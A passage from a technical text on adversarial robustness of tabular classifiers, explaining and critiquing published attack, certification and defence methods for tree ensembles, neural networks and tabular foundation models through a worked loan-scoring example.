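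Kantchelian and colleagues proved that even finding a record with a positive score, at any distance, is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case. Their proof starts from a standard hard problem, in which one must choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds. Each clause becomes a tree that outputs 1 if the clause holds and minus the number of clauses if it fails. With 13 clauses, one failure makes the total at most 12 − 13 = −1. The total can therefore be positive only if some choice satisfies every clause, so a fast method for attacking every tree ensemble would also solve the original problem quickly.

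Finding adversarial records for real models is often easier than in the worst case, but not always. In *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) timed the program on boosted trees. It took 0.06 seconds per record on a small diabetes table and 68 minutes on HIGGS, a large table of particle-physics data.

As a faster alternative, Kantchelian and colleagues repeatedly change whichever column moves the score most, until the decision reverses. This method is designed only to keep the number of changed columns small. On the loan model, it first lowers U to 50, which gives a score of 0.1, and then raises M to 12. The resulting record, (50, 12, 4), changes two columns, the minimum, but its largest change is six times as large as necessary.

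### Changing one leaf at a time

In 2020, Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, gave up the guarantee of a smallest change in return for speed. Their search moves between combinations of leaves, one from each tree:

1. Start from any record that already gets the desired decision, and note the leaf it reaches in each tree.
2. Find the point nearest to the original record that reaches the same leaves. This is easy, because those leaves allow a simple range of values in each column.
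3. List the possible combinations that differ from the current one in a single tree.
4. Among those that keep the reversed decision, move to the one nearest to the original. Stop when none is nearer than the current one.

The loan model has ten possible combinations of leaves rather than 12, because utilisation (U) can't be both above 60 in Tree 1 and at most 50 in Tree 3. Suppose the search starts at (60, 12, 3). Changing the leaf in Tree 1 puts U back above 60, and the lender refuses at 0.1. Changing the leaf in Tree 2 gives (60, 11, 3), and changing the leaf in Tree 3 gives either (60, 12, 4) or (50, 12, 4). The nearest of these is (60, 12, 4), which is the true minimum.

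The same search fails when it starts from (60, 11, 3). Three of the four neighbours are refused, and the fourth, (60, 12, 3), is no nearer. Reaching (60, 12, 4) would require changing leaves in Trees 2 and 3 at once, so the search stops at 0.5. To guard against such dead ends, Zhang and colleagues use 20 random starting points and randomly perturb finished results to see whether the search can continue.

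The program also avoids most of the work in step 3. A record can only move nearer to the original by crossing a threshold that currently holds it back, so the program checks only the trees containing such thresholds. On a 400-tree model of handwritten digits, it checked about 368 combinations per step and stopped after about 159 steps.

On the HIGGS data, the search took 0.036 seconds per record and the exact program took 52 minutes, yet their average L-infinity changes matched to three decimal places. The search's changes were 14 per cent larger than the minimum on covtype, another large table, and about twice the minimum on images. These ratios are rough because Zhang and colleagues averaged the slowest exact results over 50 records and their own over 500.

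### Reusing the columns that worked before

An auditor rarely attacks just one record. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024), Cascioli, Devos and colleagues attack 10,000 records per model and speed up the process by using the fact that attacks tend to change the same columns. On two datasets with 784 and 254 columns, fewer than 10 per cent of the columns were changed in more than 5 per cent of the adversarial records.

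Their method freezes the other columns at the record's own values and prunes the branches that the record can no longer reach. If only U and M may change on the loan model, Q stays at 4. Tree 3 loses its first test and keeps only a test on U, the number of boxes falls from 12 to six, and the search still finds (60, 12, 4). Any adversarial record for the pruned model also works on the full one, because neither the original record nor the adversarial one reaches the pruned branches.

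Freezing the wrong column can make the search miss closer adversarial records. With M frozen, the closest one it can find is (60, 11, 3), at a distance of 0.5 standard deviations. If the budget is 0.3, it finds nothing, and the applicant's refusal wrongly appears safe.

To choose the columns, Cascioli and colleagues attack 100 records and count how often each column changes. They keep the 5 per cent of columns that change most often, attack another 100 records, and check how many reversals the pruned search misses. If they cannot be 90 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 25 per cent of reversals, they enlarge the set to 10 per cent of columns, then 20, 30 and finally 40. A mixed version tries the pruned search briefly and runs the full search if that fails, so it finds an adversarial record whenever the full search would.

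They tested both versions on ten datasets with the exact program and with Veritas, a faster search from *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020). Veritas combines compatible leaves one tree at a time and looks for the most confident wrong answer within a fixed budget. The pruned search was on average 9 times as fast as the full search (range 1.4 to 36), and the mixed search was 4 times as fast. The pruned search failed to find an existing adversarial record for 7.5 per cent of records on average, and for 17 per cent at worst.

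The mixed search saved little time with Veritas and a random forest on the vehicle dataset. The pruned search found only 67 per cent of the available reversals, so the mixed search often fell back on the full search and took 38.9 minutes, compared with 42.8 for the full search alone. Cascioli and colleagues also saw no consistent gain on tables with fewer than 25 columns or with only categorical columns, so the method may not help a lender with a short application form much. It is also unsuited to measuring how far records lie from a reversal, because the nearest adversarial record may require changing a frozen column.

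Veritas ran 25 to 60 times as fast as the search by Zhang and colleagues on four datasets, with the same success rate. The tasks differ slightly, though, because Veritas as used here accepts any change within the budget, while the older search tries to make the change small.

### What a certificate adds to a failed search

An attack can fail because no adversarial record exists within its budget or because the attack is too weak to find one. For some budgets, a certificate rules out the second explanation by proving that no record within a given distance reverses the decision. The distance of any successful attack is an upper bound on the smallest change that reverses the decision, and a certified distance is a lower bound. The exact program gives both bounds if it finishes.

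A short calculation certifies the loan applicant's refusal for a budget of 0.09 standard deviations. U can fall only to 60.2, so Tree 1 still gives 0.6. Q can fall only to 3.82, so Tree 3 still gives 0.4. M can pass 12, which lets Tree 2 drop to −0.3. The lowest possible total is 0.7, so the lender refuses every record within the budget.

Adding up each tree's lowest reachable leaf is quick, but it can be too pessimistic. One tree may give its lowest value only to people above 60 per cent utilisation and another only to people at 50 or below. No applicant is both, so the sum is lower than any real score. (This can't happen on the loan model, where lower utilisation, more months and fewer enquiries never raise any tree's output.)

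Chen and colleagues tighten the bound by merging trees into small groups and keeping only combinations of leaves that a single record could reach. Checking leaves in pairs is enough, because each leaf covers a box of possible records, and if every two boxes in a set overlap, all of them share a common region. Merging every tree into one group gives the exact answer but takes exponential time, while stopping earlier still gives a valid bound. A binary search then finds the largest perturbation budget the method can certify.

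Their results show how misleading an attack alone can be. The table gives average L-infinity distances for standard boosted trees, with every feature scaled to run from 0 to 1. The attack in the last column uses only the model's decisions.

| Dataset | Certified distance | Exact minimum | Distance found by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.208 | 0.210 | 0.221 |
| Diabetes | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.064 |
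| Covtype | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0.058 |
| HIGGS | 0.0022 | 0.0028 | 0.015 |
| Webspam | 0.0005 | 0.00076 | 0.027 |

On the webspam data, the attack makes the model look about 35 times as robust as it is. The certified distance is a lower bound, so it can't overstate robustness. It is about two thirds of the true minimum on webspam and 99 per cent of it on the breast-cancer data. Computing it on HIGGS took 1.3 seconds per record, compared with 68 minutes for the exact program. A simpler method lets the threshold variables in the exact program take fractional values. This also gives a valid lower bound, but a poor one, at 0.015 on the diabetes data.

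The budget can differ between columns. An auditor can let M take any value while U and Q stay fixed, and so certify that an applicant can't get the loan by lying only about the job.

A certificate also holds under any validity rules, because if no record within the distance reverses the decision, no valid record does. A failure to certify doesn't show that a valid record reverses the decision, since the records that prevent certification may all be invalid.

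The same pair of bounds applies to a whole test set. Attacks give a lower bound on the share of records on which a model fails within a budget, and certificates give an upper bound. For many of the boosted models in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019), the two bounds are equal, which gives the exact share without a solver.

### Attacks that only send queries

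All the searches described so far are white-box attacks because they use the trees' thresholds and leaves. Rajhans and Khawarev compare three black-box attacks on random forests and XGBoost.

ZOO (zeroth-order optimization) estimates a gradient from scores. It nudges one column, divides the change in the model's loss by the size of the nudge, repeats this for every column, and then moves the record in the direction that seems to help. On the loan model, a nudge of 0.01 standard deviations changes U by 0.2 points, M by about a quarter of a month and Q by 0.02 of an enquiry. The score stays at 1.5 each time, so ZOO estimates a slope of zero for all three columns and has no direction in which to move the record.

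Square Attack makes substantial random changes, without estimating slopes, and keeps those that bring the score closer to a reversal. With a budget of 0.3 standard deviations, it might lower U by 6 points and keep the change because the score falls from 1.5 to 0.5. Raising M by 7 months then completes the reversal.

HopSkipJump uses only the model's decisions. It starts from a record that already gets the desired answer and does a binary search along the straight line to the original record to find where the decision flips. Suppose it starts at (40, 35, 4), which gets the loan. The decision flips at about (60, 13.2, 4), so the first search already comes within 0.1 standard deviations of the applicant. The attack then tests random points near the boundary to estimate the direction perpendicular to it, takes a step in that direction and repeats the process.

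### Three attacks on four security datasets

Rajhans and Khawarev summarise each attack by the Robustness Index (RI), which averages the model's accuracy over all budgets up to a maximum:

RI = (1/ε_max) ∫ accuracy(ε) dε, with ε running from 0 to ε_max.

The ten budgets range from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per column. If the model is right to refuse the loan applicant, a perfect attack fails at budgets below 0.1 and succeeds at budgets from 0.1 to 0.3, so the applicant contributes 0.33 to the average. Under ZOO, which never succeeds, the applicant contributes 1. An RI therefore depends on the attack as well as the model. Two RIs are comparable only if they have the same maximum budget.

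Rajhans and Khawarev used four datasets: phishing web addresses (10,000 records), network traffic from UNSW-NB15 (82,332 records) and NF-ToN-IoT (a sample of 40,000), and encrypted traffic from HIKARI-2021 (a sample of 20,000). They ran ZOO and Square Attack on 300 test records per model, and the slower HopSkipJump on 120.

| Dataset (columns) | Model | Accuracy before attack | RI, ZOO | RI, HopSkipJump | RI, Square Attack |
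|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing (48) | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| | XGBoost | 0.981 | **0.980** | **0.653** | **0.362** |
| UNSW-NB15 (43) | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (10) | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
| | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| HIKARI-2021 (83) | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |
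| | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

On the phishing data, XGBoost looks almost invulnerable to ZOO, although the attack's failed changes still shifted the model's SHAP values. Square Attack lowers the model's RI to 0.362. Which model looks safer also depends on the attack. On the phishing data, XGBoost looks safer under ZOO and the random forest looks safer under Square Attack. On UNSW-NB15, the forest looks safer under HopSkipJump and XGBoost looks safer under Square Attack.

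A lack of queries doesn't explain why ZOO failed. On the phishing data, it had 980 queries for every budget (20 steps of 49 queries each), while Square Attack had 150. Increasing the steps to 200 left XGBoost's RI unchanged. Over five repetitions with different random seeds, the gap between the two attacks on XGBoost averaged between 0.53 and 0.58 on every dataset, so it isn't due to chance in a single run.

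Rajhans and Khawarev conclude that the failure is intrinsic to XGBoost's flat prediction surface. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because their extra tests varied the number of queries and steps but not the size of the nudge. On the loan model, nudges of 0.1 standard deviations in both directions would reveal the drops at 60 per cent and at 12 months.

ZOO may do better against their random forests because those forests have deeper trees than their XGBoost models. Deeper trees can contain many more thresholds, so a small change to the input is more likely to cross one. This is more likely than their explanation that averaging makes the surface smoother, because an average of step functions is still flat inside each box.

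HopSkipJump came close to Square Attack on the dataset with 10 columns but fell far behind against XGBoost on the dataset with 83. This is consistent with a boundary being harder to find when there are more columns, though the datasets differ in many other ways. HopSkipJump also had only 8 rounds with 20 random samples each.

None of these attacks enforces validity rules, which may matter a great deal on the phishing data. Rajhans and Khawarev describe the 48 columns as binary or ternary, but also mention that some take a wide range of values. A column of zeros and ones has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the largest budget changes it by at most 0.15, and rounding the altered value restores the original. No actual web page could have such a fractional value in a binary column, so none could exploit the weakness the attack found there.

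The missing rules therefore make RI too low as a measure of realistic robustness, while weak attacks make it too high, and these results don't show which error is larger. Rajhans and Khawarev call their values "conservative upper bounds on realistic adversarial difficulty", but the missing rules push the values below that difficulty, not above it.

The recommendation to use Square Attack as the main test for tree ensembles is sensible for someone who can only send queries. A bank's auditor who has the model file should use a search that exploits the trees' structure, and add robustness certificates for the records whose classification the search fails to reverse.

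### Retraining on altered records

Rajhans and Khawarev then used Square Attack as a defence. They altered training records at the full budget of 0.3, added these to the original data in a proportion of one to four, and trained the models again. For XGBoost on the phishing data, the RI under Square Attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755, while accuracy on unaltered records fell by only 0.001. (The starting figure differs slightly from the 0.362 in the main comparison.)

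The gains on UNSW-NB15 were smaller. XGBoost's RI rose by 0.075 under Square Attack and by 0.081 under HopSkipJump, which was not used in the retraining. The random forest's RI rose from 0.184 to 0.340, but at the largest budget it still classified only 7 per cent of records correctly.

After retraining, the random forest for phishing fell from 0.769 to 0.720 under Square Attack and dropped slightly under the other two attacks. Rajhans and Khawarev think a budget of 0.3 was too aggressive for a model that was already fairly robust. The drop under Square Attack may also be partly noise, since their two measurements of the same forest before retraining, 0.793 and 0.769, differ by about half as much.

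Kantchelian and colleagues found a clearer drawback with their digit models. In each of 1,000 rounds of boosting, they added images with up to 28 of the 784 pixels altered, more than 11 million images in total. The resulting model was harder to fool than any other they tested when measured by L0, but easier to fool than the boosted trees they had started with when measured by L1, L2 and L-infinity.

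The retrained model's losses on the other three distances are more certain than its gain on L0. The exact solver hadn't finished with this model after a day, so Kantchelian and colleagues reported the smallest changes it had found within an hour. Smaller L0 changes may therefore exist, which would shrink the gain. On the other three distances, the changes they found were already smaller than the exact minimums for the original model. The same caution applies to the retrained phishing model, since Rajhans and Khawarev tested it only with query attacks. A search with access to its trees could lower the RI of 0.755 but not raise it.

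## Finding adversarial records for neural networks and other classifiers

Unlike tree ensembles, linear models and neural networks have a slope. A linear model's slope is the same everywhere, so a formula gives the smallest change to a record that reverses the model's decision. Attacks on neural networks repeat much the same calculation many times.

### When a formula gives the answer

A linear model multiplies each column by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and compares the total with a threshold. Logistic regression works this way. Suppose a second invented lender reads only utilisation and months in the job. It standardises each column by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. If the averages are 42 per cent and 35 months, an applicant with U = 62 and M = 11 has u = 1 and m = −1. The score is

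f = 0.4u − 0.3m − 0.2,

and the lender refuses anyone above 0. This applicant scores 0.5.

All records that score exactly 0 lie on a straight line. By L2, the shortest way to that line is at a right angle to it, which is the direction of the weights w = (0.4, −0.3). The smallest change is

r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖² = −0.5 × (0.4, −0.3) / 0.25 = (−0.8, 0.6),

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Utilisation falls by 16 points to 46, and months in the job rise by 14.4 to 25.4. Months come in whole numbers, and rounding down to 25 leaves the score at 0.005, so the lender still refuses. At 26 months, the applicant gets the loan.

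The other distances have equally short formulas:

| Distance | Rule | Change in u and m | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Move only the column with the largest weight, by score ÷ that weight | −1.25, 0 | 1.25 |
| L2 | Move along the weights | −0.80, 0.60 | 1.00 |
| L-infinity | Move every column by score ÷ the sum of the weights, ignoring signs | −0.71, 0.71 | 0.71 |

### Following the slope of a network

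A neural network passes the columns through several layers of weighted sums and non-linear functions, so its gradient changes from one record to the next. An attacker who has the network's weights can calculate the gradient at any record.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient once and moves every column by the full budget ε in whichever direction raises the model's loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction is. This is the best possible L-infinity attack on a linear model, but on a neural network the gradient may change along the way, and a single step can't correct for that.

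Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead:

1. Start from a random point within the budget.
2. Calculate the gradient there and move every column by a step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull any column that has moved further than ε back to the limit, and return to step 2.

The Basic Iterative Method (BIM) does the same without the random start. DeepFool reuses the L2 formula by treating the network as linear around the current record. It moves the record to where the boundary would then be and repeats both steps until the decision reverses.

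### Adding the rules of the table

All of these methods treat columns as independent numbers. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) introduced CAPGD, which adapts PGD to tables. CAPGD turns each validity rule into a penalty that is zero when the record obeys the rule, and subtracts the penalties from the loss it tries to raise. In the loan example, an attack that lowers U to 60 while the balance and limit still give 62 could incur a penalty of 2.

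A penalty only discourages violations, so CAPGD also repairs the record after every step. In this example, a repair could recompute U as 62, and the attack would then have to lower the balance to make progress. CAPGD adjusts its step size at set checkpoints, based on how the loss has changed, and carries over some of the momentum from earlier steps.

MOEVA is an evolutionary search that uses no gradient. It keeps a population of altered records, varies and recombines them, and selects the best for the next round. Better records have a lower predicted probability for the original class, a smaller distance from the original record and a lower total penalty for broken rules. Since MOEVA needs only the model's scores, it also works on tree ensembles.

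The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs CAPGD first and then MOEVA on the records that CAPGD failed to reverse. CAPGD is fast but misses many reversals, so CAA uses the slower MOEVA to find more. An earlier version of the work, *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), reports that this reduces computation by up to five times compared with MOEVA alone. The reduction depends on how many records the gradient stages reverse. In the paper's worked example they reverse 32 per cent of records by one count and 43 per cent by another, so MOEVA still has to process more than half. A fivefold reduction would require the gradient stages to reverse about four fifths.

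### Success and noticeability

In *TabAttackBench*, He and colleagues compared FGSM, BIM, PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W), with random noise as a baseline. C&W minimises a weighted sum of the distance and a term for the model's confidence. They attacked logistic regression, a standard neural network and two transformers, which are networks that learn how much each column should affect the interpretation of the others. They did not test tree ensembles. Three of the 11 datasets mix numbers and categories, and the other eight have only numbers.

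Four measures approximate what a person would notice: the L2 distance, the share of columns changed, the size of the changes relative to each column's spread, and the share of altered records that count as outliers. The outlier test uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between columns. But the printed formula applies it to the difference between the altered and original records, so it detects large changes rather than unusual records.

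FGSM, BIM and PGD usually reversed more decisions, while DeepFool and C&W made less noticeable changes. On the Adult dataset, nearly all the records altered by the first three counted as outliers, compared with 20 to 46 per cent for DeepFool and 14 to 34 per cent for C&W. These differences arise largely because DeepFool and C&W are designed to look for small changes, while the others tend to make the largest change allowed even when a smaller one would do. He and colleagues judge DeepFool the best compromise.

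Differences within the first group are less reliable. He et al. state a common budget of 0.3 for FGSM, BIM and PGD, on columns scaled from 0 to 1. On the phoneme dataset, which has five columns, this limits the L2 distance to 0.3 × √5 = 0.67, yet they report 1.05 for FGSM on one model and 1.27 for PGD on another. Both distances are consistent with the separate budgets of 1 listed in their appendix. PGD may therefore be known for producing distant records more because of its larger budgets than because of its method.

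PGD was also the only attack on the neural networks that regularly changed one-hot columns, altering about half of them. He et al. attribute this to its projection step, but the random start is a more likely cause. It moves a column at 0 up or down with equal probability, and clipping cancels the downward moves, which would leave about half of these columns changed. Many of the resulting records are probably invalid, since PGD doesn't enforce the one-hot encoding.

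The overall noticeability score is also flawed, because one good result can outweigh several bad ones. The score is the harmonic mean of the four measures, which was chosen to make a poor result on any one of them count heavily. It has the opposite effect because lower values are better on these measures and a harmonic mean is dominated by its lowest value. For example, three bad results of 0.69 and one good result of 0.01 have a harmonic mean of 0.04. DeepFool's advantage doesn't depend on this score, since it also appears in the separate distances and outlier rates.

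### Models that learn from examples in their input

A tabular foundation model is a transformer trained in advance on a huge number of synthetic tables. To use one, a lender supplies up to about 10,000 past applications with their outcomes, called the context, and a new application. The model predicts that application's outcome without further training.

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked two of these, TabPFNv2 and TabICL. The attacker knows the weights and the context but changes only the new record. The gradient passes through the whole network to that record, so CAPGD and CAA work as they do on any other network. The tests used three datasets with validity rules: credit applications (LCLD, 28 columns), web addresses (URL, 63) and intensive-care records (WIDS, 186).

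The table gives the percentage of positive records (those in the class of interest) that each model still labelled correctly. STG, a neural network that learns which columns to ignore, was the most robust of the seven conventional models overall.

| Dataset | Attack | TabPFNv2 | TabICL | XGBoost | Random forest | STG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | None | 59.7 | 59.6 | 67.9 | 64.6 | 66.0 |
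| | CAPGD | 22.4 | 18.5 | n/a | n/a | 56.1 |
| | CAA | **9.0** | **10.2** | 10.3 | 27.5 | 52.6 |
| URL | None | 97.1 | 96.7 | 97.4 | 95.9 | 93.3 |
| | CAPGD | 47.6 | **82.9** | n/a | n/a | 71.5 |
| | CAA | 25.2 | **20.2** | 16.3 | 48.3 | 56.9 |
| WIDS | None | 70.7 | 75.5 | 80.4 | 49.3 | 77.6 |
| | CAPGD | 49.2 | 38.2 | n/a | n/a | 64.2 |
| | CAA | 30.8 | 30.5 | 35.7 | 11.0 | 63.6 |

Djilani and colleagues conclude that foundation models are generally more vulnerable than the best conventional ones. They were more vulnerable than STG, but XGBoost did about as badly as they did, and somewhat worse on the web addresses. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also finds that TabPFN has no special weakness relative to XGBoost. It had the higher average score in all nine conditions tested across 49 datasets, although one of the gaps was within the margin of error. Those conditions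 included poisoned and distorted data, but no attack on a single new record.

Testing with a gradient attack alone can make a model look more robust than it is. On the web address dataset, TabICL's accuracy was 82.9 per cent under the gradient attack CAPGD, but 20.2 per cent when MOEVA was added. Even the second figure is too high, because MOEVA needed more rounds. Increasing them from 50 to 200 more than halved the accuracy of both foundation models on this dataset.

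### Attacks that carry over to tree ensembles

Djilani and colleagues also tested transfer attacks, using each model as a substitute for the others. The last column of the table shows results for the most damaging substitute among five conventional neural networks, which was identified only after testing, so a real attacker could expect to do somewhat less damage.

| Target (accuracy before attack) | Direct attack | From TabPFNv2 | From TabICL | From the other tree ensemble | From the best conventional network |
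|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD, random forest (64.6) | 27.5 | 30.8 | 34.8 | 39.2 | **6.5** |
| LCLD, XGBoost (67.9) | 10.3 | 32.7 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 10.2 |
| URL, random forest (95.9) | 48.3 | 82.2 | 86.5 | 78.8 | 76.3 |
| URL, XGBoost (97.4) | 16.3 | 53.1 | 61.3 | 63.0 | 46.6 |
| WIDS, random forest (49.3) | 11.0 | 29.0 | 27.7 | 33.6 | 11.9 |
| WIDS, XGBoost (80.4) | 35.7 | 57.3 | 56.7 | 72.3 | 60.8 |

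Attacks made on foundation models carry over to tree ensembles, and in five of the six cases they do more damage than attacks made on the other kind of tree ensemble. The exception is the random forest for web addresses. A foundation model is also a convenient substitute because the attacker needs only some example records and doesn't have to train it.

Records altered to fool a network called VIME reduced the accuracy of the random forest for credit applications to 6.5 per cent, while attacking the forest directly left it at 27.5 per cent. The direct attack used only MOEVA, because CAPGD can't run on trees. A thorough direct attack should do at least as well as one designed for another model, so MOEVA evidently missed many altered records that would have changed the forest's prediction.

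An attacker who knows only part of TabPFNv2's context can still greatly reduce its accuracy. On the intensive-care data, records prepared with a tenth of the context reduced accuracy from 70.5 to 36.9 per cent, and records prepared with all of it reduced accuracy to 30.8 per cent. Having the full context helped the attacker more on the credit data, where accuracy fell to 46.0 per cent with a tenth of the context and 9.2 per cent with all of it.

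### Hardening the context

The proposed defence changes the model's context but not its weights. It splits the context records into five parts, attacks one part while the model uses the other four as context, and puts the altered records back with their original labels. It does this for each part in turn, for up to 20 rounds. The alterations always start from the clean records, so they stay within a budget of 0.3. The attacker in the final test had a budget of 0.5.

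| Accuracy under CAA | LCLD | URL | WIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, original | 9.0 | 25.2 | 30.8 |
| Weights retrained against CAA | 12.0 | 31.2 | 31.1 |
| Context altered with CAPGD | 14.7 | **25.9** | 42.5 |
| Context altered with CAA | **41.2** | **69.4** | **51.5** |

Altering the context with CAA helped far more than retraining the weights, and it hardly affected accuracy on unaltered records. TabICL improved by similar amounts. Altering the context with the weaker CAPGD can make a model look more robust than it is. On the web addresses, TabPFNv2 defended this way had an accuracy of 94.7 per cent under CAPGD but only 25.9 per cent under CAA, almost the same as with no defence. Some retrained conventional networks still did better on the credit data, where one reached 69.9 per cent.

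### A label-only attack for mixed columns

*Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack for someone who sees only the model's decisions and has to change both numbers and categories. The attack picks columns at random, favouring those with large SHAP values, and proposes a new number within the valid range or a different category. It widens the changes until the decision reverses, finds the boundary by binary search as HopSkipJump does, and then moves columns back towards their original values as long as the decision stays reversed.

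The reported success rates are 95 to 100 per cent within ten iterations, across eight models and five datasets. These figures need care because the results don't include the size of the changes, and an attack can easily reverse a prediction if it may change the record enough. An iteration can also take several queries, so ten iterations may be many more than ten queries. Calculating SHAP values normally requires the model's scores, so an attacker who sees only labels would have to get them from a substitute model.

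Two of the datasets are also poor tests, because changing a record can change its true label and so make the new prediction correct. In Balance-Scale, the label is the direction a scale tips, which depends on the weights and their distances from the centre, so moving a weight can change it. In the noughts-and-crosses dataset, moving pieces on the board can also change the label.

### Choosing an attack

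| Model | Full access | Scores only | Decisions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | The formula | Nudge each column once to recover the weights, then use the formula | HopSkipJump |
| Neural network or tabular foundation model | CAPGD, then MOEVA | MOEVA or Square Attack | HopSkipJump, or Kazoom and colleagues' method for mixed columns |
| Tree ensemble | Exact program or leaf search | Square Attack or MOEVA | HopSkipJump |

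Records altered to fool several substitute models are always worth adding. They are the only option for an attacker who can't send test queries.

A suitable attack can still fail because of its settings. Rajhans and Khawarev found that a 10-step PGD did less damage to a small neural network than single-step FGSM. They then varied the step size and got these Robustness Index values on the UNSW-NB15 network data, where a lower value means a stronger attack. All columns are standardised, and the largest budget is 0.3.

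| Attack | Step size | Furthest a column can move | RI |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 1 step | The full budget | 0.30 | 0.713 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| | 0.05 | 0.30 | **0.679** |
| | 0.10 | 0.30 | **0.674** |

PGD outperforms FGSM once its steps are large enough to use the whole budget. Rajhans and Khawarev blame clipping for PGD's weaker performance at small budgets. Ten steps of 0.01 cover only 0.10, not the full 0.30 as they state, so the attack falls short at large budgets, as it would on any kind of data. On the linear lender, ten such steps lower the applicant's score only from 0.5 to 0.43, however large the budget.

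An attack can also fail because its steps are too large. He and colleagues found that BIM's success rate against one of their transformers fell from 100 to about 40 per cent on the MiniBooNE physics data as the budget grew. A larger budget allows every record that a smaller one does, so the best possible attack can't get worse. Cutting the step size from 0.2 to 0.05 and doubling the number of steps to 20 removed the drop.

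Other warning signs are accuracy that keeps falling as the search runs longer, and a substitute model that yields better attacks than the target itself. An attack that barely changes the record is also suspect. Against logistic regression on two of He and colleagues' datasets, C&W, which had only ten optimisation steps per round, changed no columns, and this made it look perfectly unnoticeable. Logistic regression is useful for catching such failures because the formula gives the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, which can be compared with the attack's change.

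## Explaining a single adversarial record

A search returns an adversarial record as a list of values, such as (60, 12, 4), and someone has to work out why the decision changed. It helps to start with displays that need only the model's scores, and then look inside the trees. Dividing the change in score among the columns comes last because it is the easiest step to misread.

### The two records side by side

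The simplest display is a table of both records, with each change in its original units and in standard deviations.

| | Original | Altered | Change | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U (utilisation, %) | 62 | 60 | −2 | −0.10 |
| M (months in job) | 11 | 12 | +1 | +0.04 |
| Q (enquiries) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 1.5 | −0.3 | −1.8 | |
| Decision | refuse | grant | | |

Showing the change in the feature's original units lets a loan officer judge whether the applicant could have made it, and showing it in standard deviations as well makes it possible to compare the change with the attack's budget.

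The table can mislead by listing changes that weren't needed. Suppose a search returned (60, 12, 3), which scores −0.9. To test each change, put the old value back and score the record again. Restoring U to 62 raises the score to 0.1, a refusal, so that change was necessary. Restoring M gives −0.1 and restoring Q gives −0.3, so the applicant still gets the loan if either change is undone alone. Restoring both gives 0.5, a refusal, so after undoing one change, the analyst has to test the others again from the new record.

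Standard deviations can also mislead when a column is skewed. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) uses census data in which 90 per cent of people report no capital gains and a few report up to 100,000 dollars. Those few inflate the standard deviation, so a change from 3,411 to 0 looks modest even though it moves a person from a small minority into the large majority. Adding each value's percentile to the table makes this move visible.

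### One column at a time

An individual conditional expectation curve shows how the model's score for one applicant changes as one column varies and the others stay fixed. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) introduced plots of these curves, with one curve per record. The older partial dependence plot averages the curves of all records, which can hide how the model treats any one of them.

For the loan applicant, each curve is a set of steps:

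| Column that varies | Score |
|---|---|
| U, with M = 11 and Q = 4 | 0.1 up to 50; 0.5 above 50 and up to 60; 1.5 above 60 |
| M, with U = 62 and Q = 4 | 1.5 under 12; 0.7 from 12 |
| Q, with U = 62 and M = 11 | 0.9 up to 3; 1.5 above 3 |

The chart needs a horizontal line at 0, where the decision changes, and a mark at the applicant's own value. None of the three curves reaches the line, so the refusal looks secure. Redrawing the U curve with M at 12 shows that the refusal can be reversed, because the score now drops from 0.7 to −0.3 at 60 per cent.

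The way a program draws the curve can also make it inaccurate. The What-If Tool, an interactive program from Google, calculates the score at ten equally spaced points between a column's smallest and largest values. If U runs from 0 to 100, the points on either side of 60 are 55.6 and 66.7, and joining them turns the jump into a slope. On that chart, lowering U from 62 to 60 seems to reduce the score by 0.18, but the actual reduction is 1.0. Users can set a narrower range by hand. For a tree ensemble, it is better to read the thresholds from the model and draw the steps exactly.

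A flat curve is worth investigating. Wexler and colleagues describe a researcher who expected a column to matter but found its curve flat on every record they tried. A bug had kept the column from reaching the live model. A flat curve on just one record is weaker evidence of such a bug, since the column may matter only in combination with others.

### A map of two columns

When two columns changed, put one on each axis and colour the map by score. With Q held at 4, the loan model's map has six boxes:

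| | U 50 or less | U above 50, up to 60 | U above 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M 12 or more | −0.7, grant | **−0.3, grant (altered record)** | 0.7, refuse |
| M under 12 | 0.1, refuse | 0.5, refuse | **1.5, refuse (applicant)** |

The map shows the joint change. Moving straight left or straight up from the applicant's box leads only to more refusals, while moving diagonally leads to a loan. If the axes are in standard deviations, the map also shows that the applicant is very close to the corner where four boxes meet.

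In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) at Wells Fargo, a US bank, use a similar map to criticise tree models in general. They mark a refused and an accepted applicant on opposite sides of a boundary. The applicants' scores differ by the same amount however close together the two are, and Nair and colleagues argue that no lender could justify such a rule to the person refused.

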